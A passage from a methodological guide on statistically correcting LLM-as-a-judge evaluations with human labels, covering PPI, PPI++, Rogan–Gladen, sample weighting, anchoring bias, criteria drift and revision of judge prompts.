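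Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes that compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 were the judges, and the calibration sample was a random tenth of the votes, about 40 to 50 each time. Over 1,000 random splits, the intervals from raw verdicts never contained the true win rate in several comparisons. The corrected intervals all contained it at least about as often as they should. Their widths were 0.27 to 0.30 for PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 for PPI and 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan–Gladen, and an interval 0.96 wide rules out almost nothing. An ordinary interval from the same human votes alone would be at most about 0.26 wide, so although the corrections protected the result from the judges' bias, these weak judges seem to have added no precision.

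### When the sample comes from somewhere else

PPI and PPI++ need a calibration sample with the same mix of good and bad answers as the batch. Teams often break this condition by reusing last month's labels.

Suppose the system gets worse and only 50% of its new answers deserve a pass. With unchanged error rates, the judge passes 0.5 × 0.957 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 73% of them. Subtracting the old difference of 12 points gives 61%, which is 11 points too high, because a lenient judge makes more mistakes when more of the answers are bad. Rogan–Gladen gives (0.73 + 0.50 − 1) / 0.457, or 50%. Its large weight on the gap now helps, because the gap reflects a real drop in quality.

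Lee and colleagues recommend Rogan–Gladen despite its imprecision, mainly because it stays unbiased when the true pass rate differs between the calibration sample and the batch. In their simulation, the true pass rate was 50% in the batch and anywhere from 25% to 75% in the calibration sample. Of the methods compared, only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased across that range.

The method also lets a team choose how many good and bad answers go into the calibration sample. In the example, most of the uncertainty comes from estimating specificity on only 30 bad answers. A sample of 56 bad and 44 good answers would cut the standard error from 0.082 to about 0.072. The team can set this mix only if it already has labelled answers to draw from. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of about ten good and ten bad answers and using its error rates to set the proportions.

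All of this assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for every system, but they often differ. Suppose the team takes the error rates from its sample, in which system A has a true pass rate of 70%, and applies them to system B. B's true pass rate is 75%, and its mistakes are easier to spot, so the judge fails 80% of its bad answers instead of 50%. The judge then passes 77% of B's answers, which the formula adjusts to 59%, so B appears 11 points worse than A when it is actually five points better.

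Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answering questions from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, J was similar for the two systems in mathematics (0.64 and 0.67) but very different in biology (0.18 and 0.53). In biology, a comparison that used one set of error rates for both systems confidently favoured the wrong one. Fiedler's simulations show that a low J makes this problem worse, because the correction divides any mismatch in the error rates by J. In the worst case tested, the corrected result was further from the truth than the raw verdicts.

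Fiedler recommends publishing J for each system, with an interval, before comparing the systems. If J clearly differs between two systems, each needs its own calibration sample, which removes much of the saving from sharing one. PPI++ is the better choice when every system has a fresh random sample. Rogan–Gladen is for cases where the pass rate has changed, new labels are unavailable, and the team has evidence that the judge's error rates have stayed the same.

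### What anchored labels do to the estimate

Every correction treats the reviewers' labels as the truth. If the reviewers saw the judge's verdicts first, some of the judge's errors will remain in their labels.

Suppose anchoring makes the reviewers let half of the 18 errors stand. On average they object to 7.5 of the false passes and 1.5 of the false fails, so the measured difference falls from 12 points to six. The PPI estimate rises from 0.68 to 0.80 − 0.06 = 0.74, and the Rogan–Gladen estimate rises from 0.66 to 0.73.

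The problem doesn't show in the output. The standard error of the PPI estimate falls from 0.043 to 0.032 because the judge and the reviewers now differ less often, and the 95% interval, 0.68 to 0.80, looks as if it came from a better judge. Collecting more labels in the same way only narrows the interval around 0.74. The interval reflects sampling error, not errors that every label shares. It also leaves out any bias that reviewers and the judge share, even when the labels are blind.

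Verdict-first labels are still useful in the calculation. PPI accepts predictions from any source, and Dorner and colleagues note that the cheap scores could come from crowdworkers instead of a model. A team that has already reviewed a whole batch verdict-first can use those labels as improved predictions, and correct them by having other reviewers label a random 100 of the same answers blind. In the example, the squared correlation with the blind labels would be 0.61 for the verdict-first labels, against 0.30 for the judge's own verdicts. The earlier review then makes the estimate more precise without adding its bias to it.

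### Weighting a targeted sample

The calculations so far assume that every answer had the same chance of human review. When a rule sends some verdicts to people more often than others, the calculation has to weight each human label by the number of answers it represents.

Say the team reviews 50 of the judge's 200 fails and 50 of its 800 passes. Reviewers pass eight of the first group and 41 of the second. The simple average, 49 out of 100, is far too low because the sample contains too many of the judge's fails. Each reviewed fail had a 25% chance of selection and represents four answers. Each reviewed pass had a chance of 6.25% and represents 16. The weighted pass rate is

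(8 × 4 + 41 × 16) / 1,000 = 68.8%.

Kim combines the weights with the judge's verdicts. For N answers, let fᵢ be the judge's verdict on answer i, Yᵢ the human label, πᵢ the chance of selection, and δᵢ equal to 1 if a person reviewed the answer and 0 otherwise. The estimate is

(1/N) Σ [ fᵢ + (δᵢ/πᵢ)(Yᵢ − fᵢ) ].

Every answer is first counted using the judge's verdict. Each reviewed answer then adds the reviewer's correction, multiplied by the number of answers it represents. In the example, eight reversed fails add 32 passes and nine reversed passes remove 144, so 800 becomes 688, the same result as before. The estimate remains valid even if the judge is poor, because it depends on selection probabilities that the team set and recorded.

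Concentrating human checks on the judge's fails can make the overall score less precise. The standard error of this estimate is about 0.045, but it would be 0.038 with checks on 80 of the passes and 20 of the fails. The judge's passes and fails are about equally uncertain here, so sampling them in proportion to their numbers is best for precision. A team that wants to correct the fails might still prefer to concentrate on them.

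Splitting the reviews unevenly helps when the judge is much more reliable on some material than on other material. Kim considers 1,000 items. The judge predicts human ratings well on half of them (R² of 0.8, where R² is the squared correlation between the two) and badly on the other half (0.3). To match the precision of 200 human ratings, the team needs 33 reviews from the first half and 61 from the second, 94 in all. By the same formula, an even split would need about 101. The largest reduction Kim reports from splitting the reviews this way is 12.9%, and with R² values of 0.6 and 0.3 it is barely 2%. A badly chosen split can increase the number of reviews by far more than this, and one valid plan for the same 1,000 items uses 195.

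### How many human labels to collect

R² also determines how many labels a judge can save. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, derived a rule of thumb for PPI++ with a very large number of judged answers:

labels needed with the judge ≈ (1 − R²) × labels needed without it.

For pass-or-fail verdicts, a team can calculate R² from the true pass rate θ and the judge's sensitivity q₁ and specificity. The covariance of verdicts and labels is θ(q₁ − p), where p is the judge's pass rate. In the sample, this is 0.7 × (0.957 − 0.82) = 0.096. Squaring the covariance and dividing by the product of the two variances, 0.21 and 0.148, gives an R² of 0.30.

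Without the judge, the team would need about 323 human labels to estimate the pass rate to within five percentage points at 95% confidence. It would need about 246 with 1,000 judged answers, and about 227 with an unlimited number. This judge, which agrees with people 82% of the time, therefore reduces the labelling by at most 30%. Arawjo suggests using a judge in a correction if its R² is at least about 0.4, and not using it if its R² is below 0.2. This judge falls in the doubtful range between them.

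Having the judge rate more answers helps mainly when the judge is good, and even then only up to a limit. In one of Kim's examples, a team wants the precision of 200 human ratings, and R² is 0.7. The team needs 100 human ratings if the judge rates 400 items and 65 if it rates 2,000. It needs at least 60 no matter how many items the judge rates.

When two systems answer the same questions, Chen, Guo and Li recommend working with the difference between them on each question. The judge's usefulness then depends on how well it predicts that difference. A judge that is too lenient on a difficult question may be equally lenient to both systems, in which case the error cancels out. But a judge that distinguishes good answers from bad ones fairly well may still be poor at identifying which of two similar systems did better.

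There is a limit to how many human labels a judge can replace when evaluating the newest systems. Dorner and colleagues proved that if a pass-or-fail judge is no more accurate at the task than the system it evaluates, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. In their experiments the reduction was usually smaller, and it exceeded half only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones. The proof covers judges that grade from their own knowledge of the answer, but it still explains why a team evaluating a model as good as its judge should plan to collect almost as many human labels as it would without one.

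These formulas use R² as a known value, but in practice researchers estimate it from a pilot sample. If the estimate is too high, the main study will have too few labels.

### When there are very few labels

PPI++ carries some risk despite its reputation for having none, because the team has to estimate λ, the weight given to the judge, from the same human labels that were too few to give a good answer on their own. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the right λ guarantees an estimate at least as precise as the human labels alone, since a useless judge gets a weight of zero.

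Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated in *No Free Lunch* that, for normally distributed scores and n human labels, PPI++ improves on the human labels alone only if the correlation between judge and people exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 with 20 labels and 0.10 with 100. Using the same labels both to choose λ and to compute the estimate also tends to produce intervals that are too narrow. *Cross-fitting* corrects this by splitting the labels in half, choosing λ on one half and computing the estimate on the other, then swapping the halves and averaging the results. This raises the required correlation to 0.35 with 20 labels, since each half has only ten. The judge in the example, with a correlation of 0.55, exceeds both thresholds, but the judges that did worst in the Chatbot Arena test probably would not.

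Rogan–Gladen is even more fragile. In a calibration sample of 20, about six answers would be bad, and the judge might correctly fail three of them. With sensitivity unchanged, the estimate would drop from 66% to 46% if the judge failed only two, and rise to 75% if it failed four.

A team with few labels can accept a little bias in exchange for a more stable estimate. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the system's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but keep the error rates within a plausible range. They derive this range from the human labels, and it is wide when there are few of them. This method lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that treat all items alike. A version that estimates error rates separately for different levels of the judge's confidence lowered it by up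 to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. The gains were largest where labels were scarcest.

A decent judge can make a small human-labelled sample useful. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, measured what share of a shopping search engine's top four results were relevant. Adding verdicts from Claude 3 Sonnet to 30 human-labelled queries cut the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50 percentage points, the same reduction as labelling 18 more queries. Having the judge grade 60,000 queries was hardly better than having it grade 3,000. In a live system, the method used 100 human labels and 8,400 judged queries to rank three versions of the search engine, and a later trial with customers confirmed the order. The judge's uncorrected scores could not separate the versions because it overrated all of them by similar amounts.

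There is no exact minimum number of labels. Arawjo's software will not compute a correction from fewer than 15, a cut-off based loosely on simulations. In the example, 15 human labels alone would give an interval of more than 20 points either side of the estimate, and adding this judge's verdicts would not narrow it much.

### Stopping when the interval is narrow enough

Many teams don't fix the number of labels in advance. They review some answers, check the confidence interval, and continue until it is narrow enough or clears some target. An ordinary 95% interval then loses its guarantee. It has a 5% chance of missing the true value at one planned look, and every further look adds another chance to stop when the interval is wrong.

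A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, updated as labels arrive, that has at least a 95% chance of containing the truth at every point in the series. The team can stop whenever it likes. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, combined this with a selection rule that learns during the review. It works in four steps:

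1. Send answers to people at a constant random rate until there are at least 30 labels.
2. Use the labels so far to predict, from the judges' outputs, how uncertain the human label is on each new answer.
3. Review the answer with a probability proportional to that uncertainty, but never below a fixed minimum.
4. Weight the label by its chance of selection, combine it with the judges' outputs, and update the interval.

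The minimum in the third step limits how large the weights can get. If a person reviewed an answer that had a 1% chance of review, its correction would count 100 times, and one surprising label could greatly change the estimate.

On Chatbot Arena votes, the method needed about 870 human labels on average to reach an interval 0.10 wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best existing method of the same kind. But being able to stop at any time requires more labels. If the team fixes the number beforehand, an ordinary 95% interval of that width needs at most 385 random human labels and no LLM judge. A team running a one-off evaluation should therefore fix its sample size in advance. Confidence sequences suit continuous monitoring, where somebody checks the figures every day and acts on them.

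Even then, the guarantee depends on answers coming from the same source throughout. If the developer updates the system halfway through, the interval describes a mix of the old and new versions, and the team should start a new sequence.

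## Using human corrections to change the judge or its criteria

Statistical corrections fix the score but leave the judge as it was, so it will make the same mistakes on the next batch. A team can also use its reviewers' decisions to improve the judge. The team looks for patterns among the overruled verdicts, revises the prompt, and then uses labels that played no part in the revision to measure whether the new version agrees better with people.

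### From overruled verdicts to a new prompt

The team starts by collecting the overruled verdicts and sorting them by cause, because only some causes call for a new prompt:

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing criterion | Nothing in the rubric forbids promising a refund | Add the criterion |
| Vague wording | The judge reads "brief" as under 50 words | Define the term or add examples |
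| Missing information | The judge can't see the current price list | Supply the document |
| Bias | The judge prefers the first answer | Run both orders |
| Reviewer's mistake | The reviewer overlooked a sentence | Restore the verdict |

After revising the prompt, the team reruns the judge on items whose verdicts people accepted as well as those they overruled. A revision that fixes known failures can also make previously correct verdicts wrong, as Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) point out in *PromptOps*.

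Sorting disagreements by cause can reveal a criterion that reviewers apply without stating it. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026), a judge assessed when an AI facilitator should speak in a group discussion. Its first rubric agreed with people at a kappa of 0.29. After studying the agreements and disagreements, the researchers noticed that people considered the state of the conversation first and then the facilitator's action. A two-stage rubric that followed this order reached 0.70. That figure comes from 50 decision points, which appear to include the cases used to revise the rubric, so agreement on new cases may be lower. Training the facilitator with the original judge had also taught it to speak up after a fixed number of turns, which no annotator had endorsed.

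Revising a rubric doesn't always change the judge's verdicts. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of rubrics for medical conversations without changing the conversations or answers. A judge that followed the rubric would have reversed its verdict every time, but verdicts reversed in only 17% to 32% of cases. If a revision has no effect, the judge may be ignoring a well-worded rubric.

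Pasting corrected items into the prompt as examples is quicker than rewriting a rubric, but the mix of accepted and rejected examples can change the judge's verdicts. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) had a small judge, Llama 3.1 8B, decide whether answers about videos matched a reference, varying the four examples in the prompt while keeping the answers fixed. With two accepted and two rejected examples, or one accepted and three rejected, the judge's acceptance rate stayed within 2.5 points of the human rate. With three accepted and one rejected, it accepted 86% of the answers in one dataset, where people accepted 56.5%, and 83% in another, where people accepted 63.5%. Only one set of examples had this mix, and it also covered different types of question from the other sets, but tests with a single example showed a similar pattern.

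This result is a warning to teams that review only the judge's fails. Every correction they collect changes a fail to a pass, so adding those corrections to the prompt would give the judge only examples of passes.

### Testing on labels the revision did not use

Suppose a team tries 13 judge prompts on 20 labelled items, and each prompt would match human labels on 80% of new items. If the prompts' mistakes are unrelated, the best one will match nearly 19 of the 20 labels on average, just by luck. The team would then report 93% agreement for a judge whose actual rate is 80%, the same as the other 12.

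In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) scored 540 texts for faithfulness to source data without seeing the judge's scores, then repeatedly adjusted the prompt until DeepSeek V4 Pro matched their labels better. Weighted kappa was 0.555 on those texts but 0.350 on 108 others whose labels they had kept back. With the same prompt, three other models' agreement differed by at most 0.05 between the two sets. The prompt had apparently become too closely fitted to DeepSeek's behaviour on the first set, though with 108 texts some of the drop could be chance.

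The choice of judge affected the study's main result. DeepSeek's scores suggested that false source data lowered faithfulness by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. Kimi K3 agreed more closely with people and remained stable on the new texts, and its scores suggested a drop of 0.05 points.

Held-back human labels are still needed to check a revised rubric, because judges can agree more with one another without agreeing more with people. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a model rewrite the rubric clauses on which five judges disagreed most. On news summaries, this raised agreement among the judges by 0.069 (Krippendorff's alpha), but their agreement with experts barely changed (−0.007, 95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021). On two other datasets, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

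Held-back labels also become less useful as a test when a team reuses them. If it tries ten revisions on the same 100 items and keeps the best one, those items have helped to choose the prompt, so they no longer test it independently. A monthly random audit can replace them with new labels. The team can test the current judge on each month's blind labels before adding them to the pool it uses for revisions.

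### When anchored labels guide the revision

Blind labels matter as much here as they do in estimation. In the earlier sample of 100 answers, the judge was wrong on 18, and reviewers who saw its verdicts first let nine of those errors stand. A team that chose between revised judges by agreement with those reviewers' labels would prefer one that repeated the nine errors, with 100% agreement, to one that got all 100 answers right, with 91%.

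Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, observed this kind of distortion with parsers, programs that work out the grammar of a sentence. Two parsers were almost equally accurate when scored against labels people made from scratch (82.3% and 82.1%). Against labels people made by correcting the first parser's output, the first scored 89.2% and the second 84.9%. When people corrected the second parser's output instead, the second parser had the advantage. The corrected labels were also somewhat worse. Where they differed from the labels made from scratch, annotators who didn't know the source preferred the ones made from scratch 57% to 64% of the time.

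It is less certain whether such labels make a model steadily worse over repeated rounds. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) tested this with students who labelled tweets. Each student in one group received label suggestions from a model retrained on that student's own decisions. The group accepted 68% of suggestions in the first round and 69% in the second, and the researchers found no general amplification of bias. But the effect varied considerably between students, and each model learned from at most 70 of a student's labels. The researchers also removed one student who had accepted almost every suggestion in under a second. A review pipeline without a similar check would use that person's labels to update the judge.

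### Why people need to see outputs before they can state criteria

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found that people often work out what they want while grading, and named the resulting change in standards *criteria drift*. This complicates revising a rubric, which assumes that reviewers already know what they want.

EvalGen is a tool that helps developers write automatic checks. GPT-4 reads the prompt of the system under test and suggests criteria, which the developer can edit, delete or add to. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, either as code or as a prompt for an LLM judge. Meanwhile, the developer marks outputs as good or bad. For each criterion, the tool selects the candidate that best matches these grades. A report card then shows how many bad outputs the checks catch and how many good ones they wrongly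 fail.

Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE, a tool that chooses criteria automatically. On product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad outputs, while SPADE's nine caught 49%. Both tools wrongly failed 39% of the good outputs. On summaries of medical calls, both caught 33% of the bad outputs, EvalGen with three checks and SPADE with five. EvalGen used 16 graded outputs per task, while SPADE had access to all the labels.

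Nine professional developers then tried EvalGen, mostly on a system that picked out well-known people and things mentioned in tweets. Five of them changed their criteria as they graded, adding new ones when they saw kinds of mistakes they hadn't anticipated and reinterpreting ones they already had. Two developers at first failed any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require only that *most* of the items be proper nouns. Another noticed that the system sometimes turned "#Nike" into "Nike" and had to decide whether that was acceptable. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this developer said.

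Developers therefore needed criteria to grade the outputs, but had to discover those criteria by grading. Reading a varied batch before writing the rubric helps, and one participant thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first. But those who graded first still refined their criteria later.

Some of this drift is learning, as when a reviewer notices a new kind of error. Relaxing "all" to "most" is harder to assess, because it may correct an unreasonable demand or lower the standard to whatever the system achieves. If the standard adapts to the system, a reviewer who sees a weak system first could end up with an easier standard than one who starts with a strong system. Reviewing a mix of outputs from several systems while writing the criteria reduces this risk.

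Shankar and colleagues doubt that participants' criteria would settle with more time, since participants were adapting them to the outputs they saw. The sessions lasted about an hour, so the question remains open.

### When to judge earlier items again

Once a criterion changes, labels made under the old version may be wrong. How many need another look depends on the change:

- If the criterion has become easier, as when "all" becomes "most", earlier passes still stand and reviewers need to recheck only the fails.
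- If it has become stricter, they need to recheck only the passes.
- If it is new, or has changed in meaning, they need to recheck every item on that criterion.

If reviewers passed 60 answers and failed 40, relaxing a criterion means rereading the 40 that failed. They should do this before anyone measures the revised judge, because otherwise the judge will be marked wrong for following the new rule. They also need to recheck earlier work if their standards shifted while the written rubric stayed the same, which repeated items in the queue can reveal. The judge must run again on every answer, since scores from two versions of a prompt aren't comparable. If system A's answers were scored with the old version and system B's with the new one, a change in standards could look like a difference in quality.

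A judge can also change without the team's knowledge when its provider updates the model. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes mixing a fixed set of human-labelled items into the judge's work at regular intervals. A change in the system under evaluation can't affect the scores on these items, so a shift in those scores suggests that the judge has changed. When the criteria change, the team has to update the human labels and start a new baseline.

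### Keeping the judge's prompt up to date

Even an unchanged judge can lose agreement with people when the material it evaluates changes. *PromptOps*, published in November 2026, automates the revision of the judge's prompt in response. One component determines when to revise the prompt, a second chooses a revision method, a third selects the labelled items to learn from, and a fourth writes the new prompt. The paper tests five methods, including rewriting the rubric, searching for better examples, and having a model review past errors.

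Kleinkop and colleagues ran this loop on conversations between shoppers and chatbots, which people had scored from 1 to 5. Each run had 500 turns, and the judge scored each one before its label could influence the prompt. After turn 214, the researchers abruptly changed the mix of good and bad conversations. The table shows how much each method reduced the judge's average error compared with the original prompt, on the runs that began with low-scoring conversations:

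| Judge and method | Before the change | Just after it | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano, rubric rewriting | 58% | −12% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, reflection then examples | 51% | 21% | 27% |
| Gemma 4, rules and examples | 59% | 31% | 51% |

The negative figure means that the revised rubric did worse than the original prompt. The rubric had probably been fitted too closely to the earlier conversations, although the experiment doesn't prove this. Later revisions beat the original prompt again, but usually by less than before. No method was best for both judges.

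Revising in response to recent errors mostly worked better than revising on a schedule. With a trigger based on the last 20 labels, the average error for rubric rewriting fell from 0.53 to 0.47 points, though revisions were more frequent. In all these tests, a reliable human score arrived immediately for every turn. Real reviewers label only a fraction of the items, often days later, and sometimes disagree, so a trigger that needs 20 recent labels would respond more slowly.

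### Keeping earlier scores out of the judge's prompt

When a team runs a revised judge on old items, the prompt may still contain the previous score. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, showed that this can influence the new one. They had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5 under three conditions:

- the text with no history
- the text with a note that it was a revision
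- the text with that note, an attempt number and a previous score.

The previous score was a random number below 4, the threshold for acceptance, so it did not depend on the text. The table compares the third condition with the first. Cohen's *d* is the difference divided by the typical spread of the scores.

| Judge | Change in score | Cohen's *d* | Change in acceptance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
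| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −0.44 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.67 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.25 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −0.71 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −0.51 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −0.18 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | −0.09 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | −0.02 | +4.2 |

Scores fell clearly for all but the last model, though the effect on Llama 3.3 70B was tiny. The effect was weakest for code reviews. The third condition also added an attempt number, so the score may not account for the whole drop. The experiment also didn't test high previous scores, and newer models may respond differently.

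A second test used real business messages with human labels. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these mistakes when it judged the messages without the old label, but only 11.3% when the prompt included it. A team that leaves old verdicts in the prompt could therefore conclude that a good revision has failed.

Telling the judge to ignore the history does not always work. On one summary, the history lowered GPT-4.1's score by 0.43 points with the ordinary prompt, 0.46 with a warning to disregard the history, and 0.63 with instructions to assess each criterion step by step. The researchers also put a wrong label in the prompt for 219 messages that the older classifier had labelled correctly. The wrong label lowered accuracy by 7.8 points with the ordinary prompt but did not lower it with the warning.

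A human verdict may be even harder for a judge to set aside. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, a false note about an expert's verdict overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts by judges that could run their own checks. Even a casual remark from someone who admitted only skimming the work reversed about one in ten. Notes credited to an expert had the most influence, and those credited to an earlier LLM judge had the least. The tested countermeasures reduced the harm but also made judges ignore notes that would have corrected a mistake.

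To get a fresh verdict, the pipeline should start a new session and send the judge only the item, the rubric and examples taken from other items. Earlier scores and reviewers' comments belong in the stored record. A team may still show the judge a human correction to get objections to it, but shouldn't count the reply as an independent verdict.

### Letting experts write the requirements first

In Dietz's prototype, experts write the requirements, or "nuggets", and the judge only looks for them in the answers. After the expert previews the matches, the judge grades every answer against every nugget, and the tool combines the grades into a ranking. The expert can then change the weights, isolate a single nugget, and check whether low-ranked answers lack useful information. The prototype has not yet been tested in a comparative trial.

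The design keeps the judge's verdict from anchoring people. It also replaces a single overall score, which is hard to produce and interpret, with decisions that another person can check one by one. Dietz expects the preview to limit criteria drift by exposing problems with the wording early. The findings on EvalGen suggest that new answers will still prompt people to add requirements. Adding one takes less work with this design because the judge can search all the earlier answers for it, so people don't have to grade them again.

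The first few answers an expert reads can also bias the whole list, and randomising the order of the answers only stops this bias from consistently favouring one system. Dietz recommends recording the order and considering it during quality control. An expert who expects a certain system to win could also adjust the weights until it does, so the team should finalise the weights before looking at the ranking.

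The judge can make matching errors too. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared three LLM judges with experts on whether answers satisfied individual rubric items. When the experts said that an answer failed an item, the judges agreed 89% to 98% of the time. But the judges were stricter overall, probably because they treated partial fulfilment differently. In a nugget system, a judge that is slow to recognise a match would mark good answers down for omitting required information that they contain, and would overlook forbidden content. People should therefore label a random sample of matches and non-matches without seeing the judge's verdicts, separately for required and forbidden nuggets.
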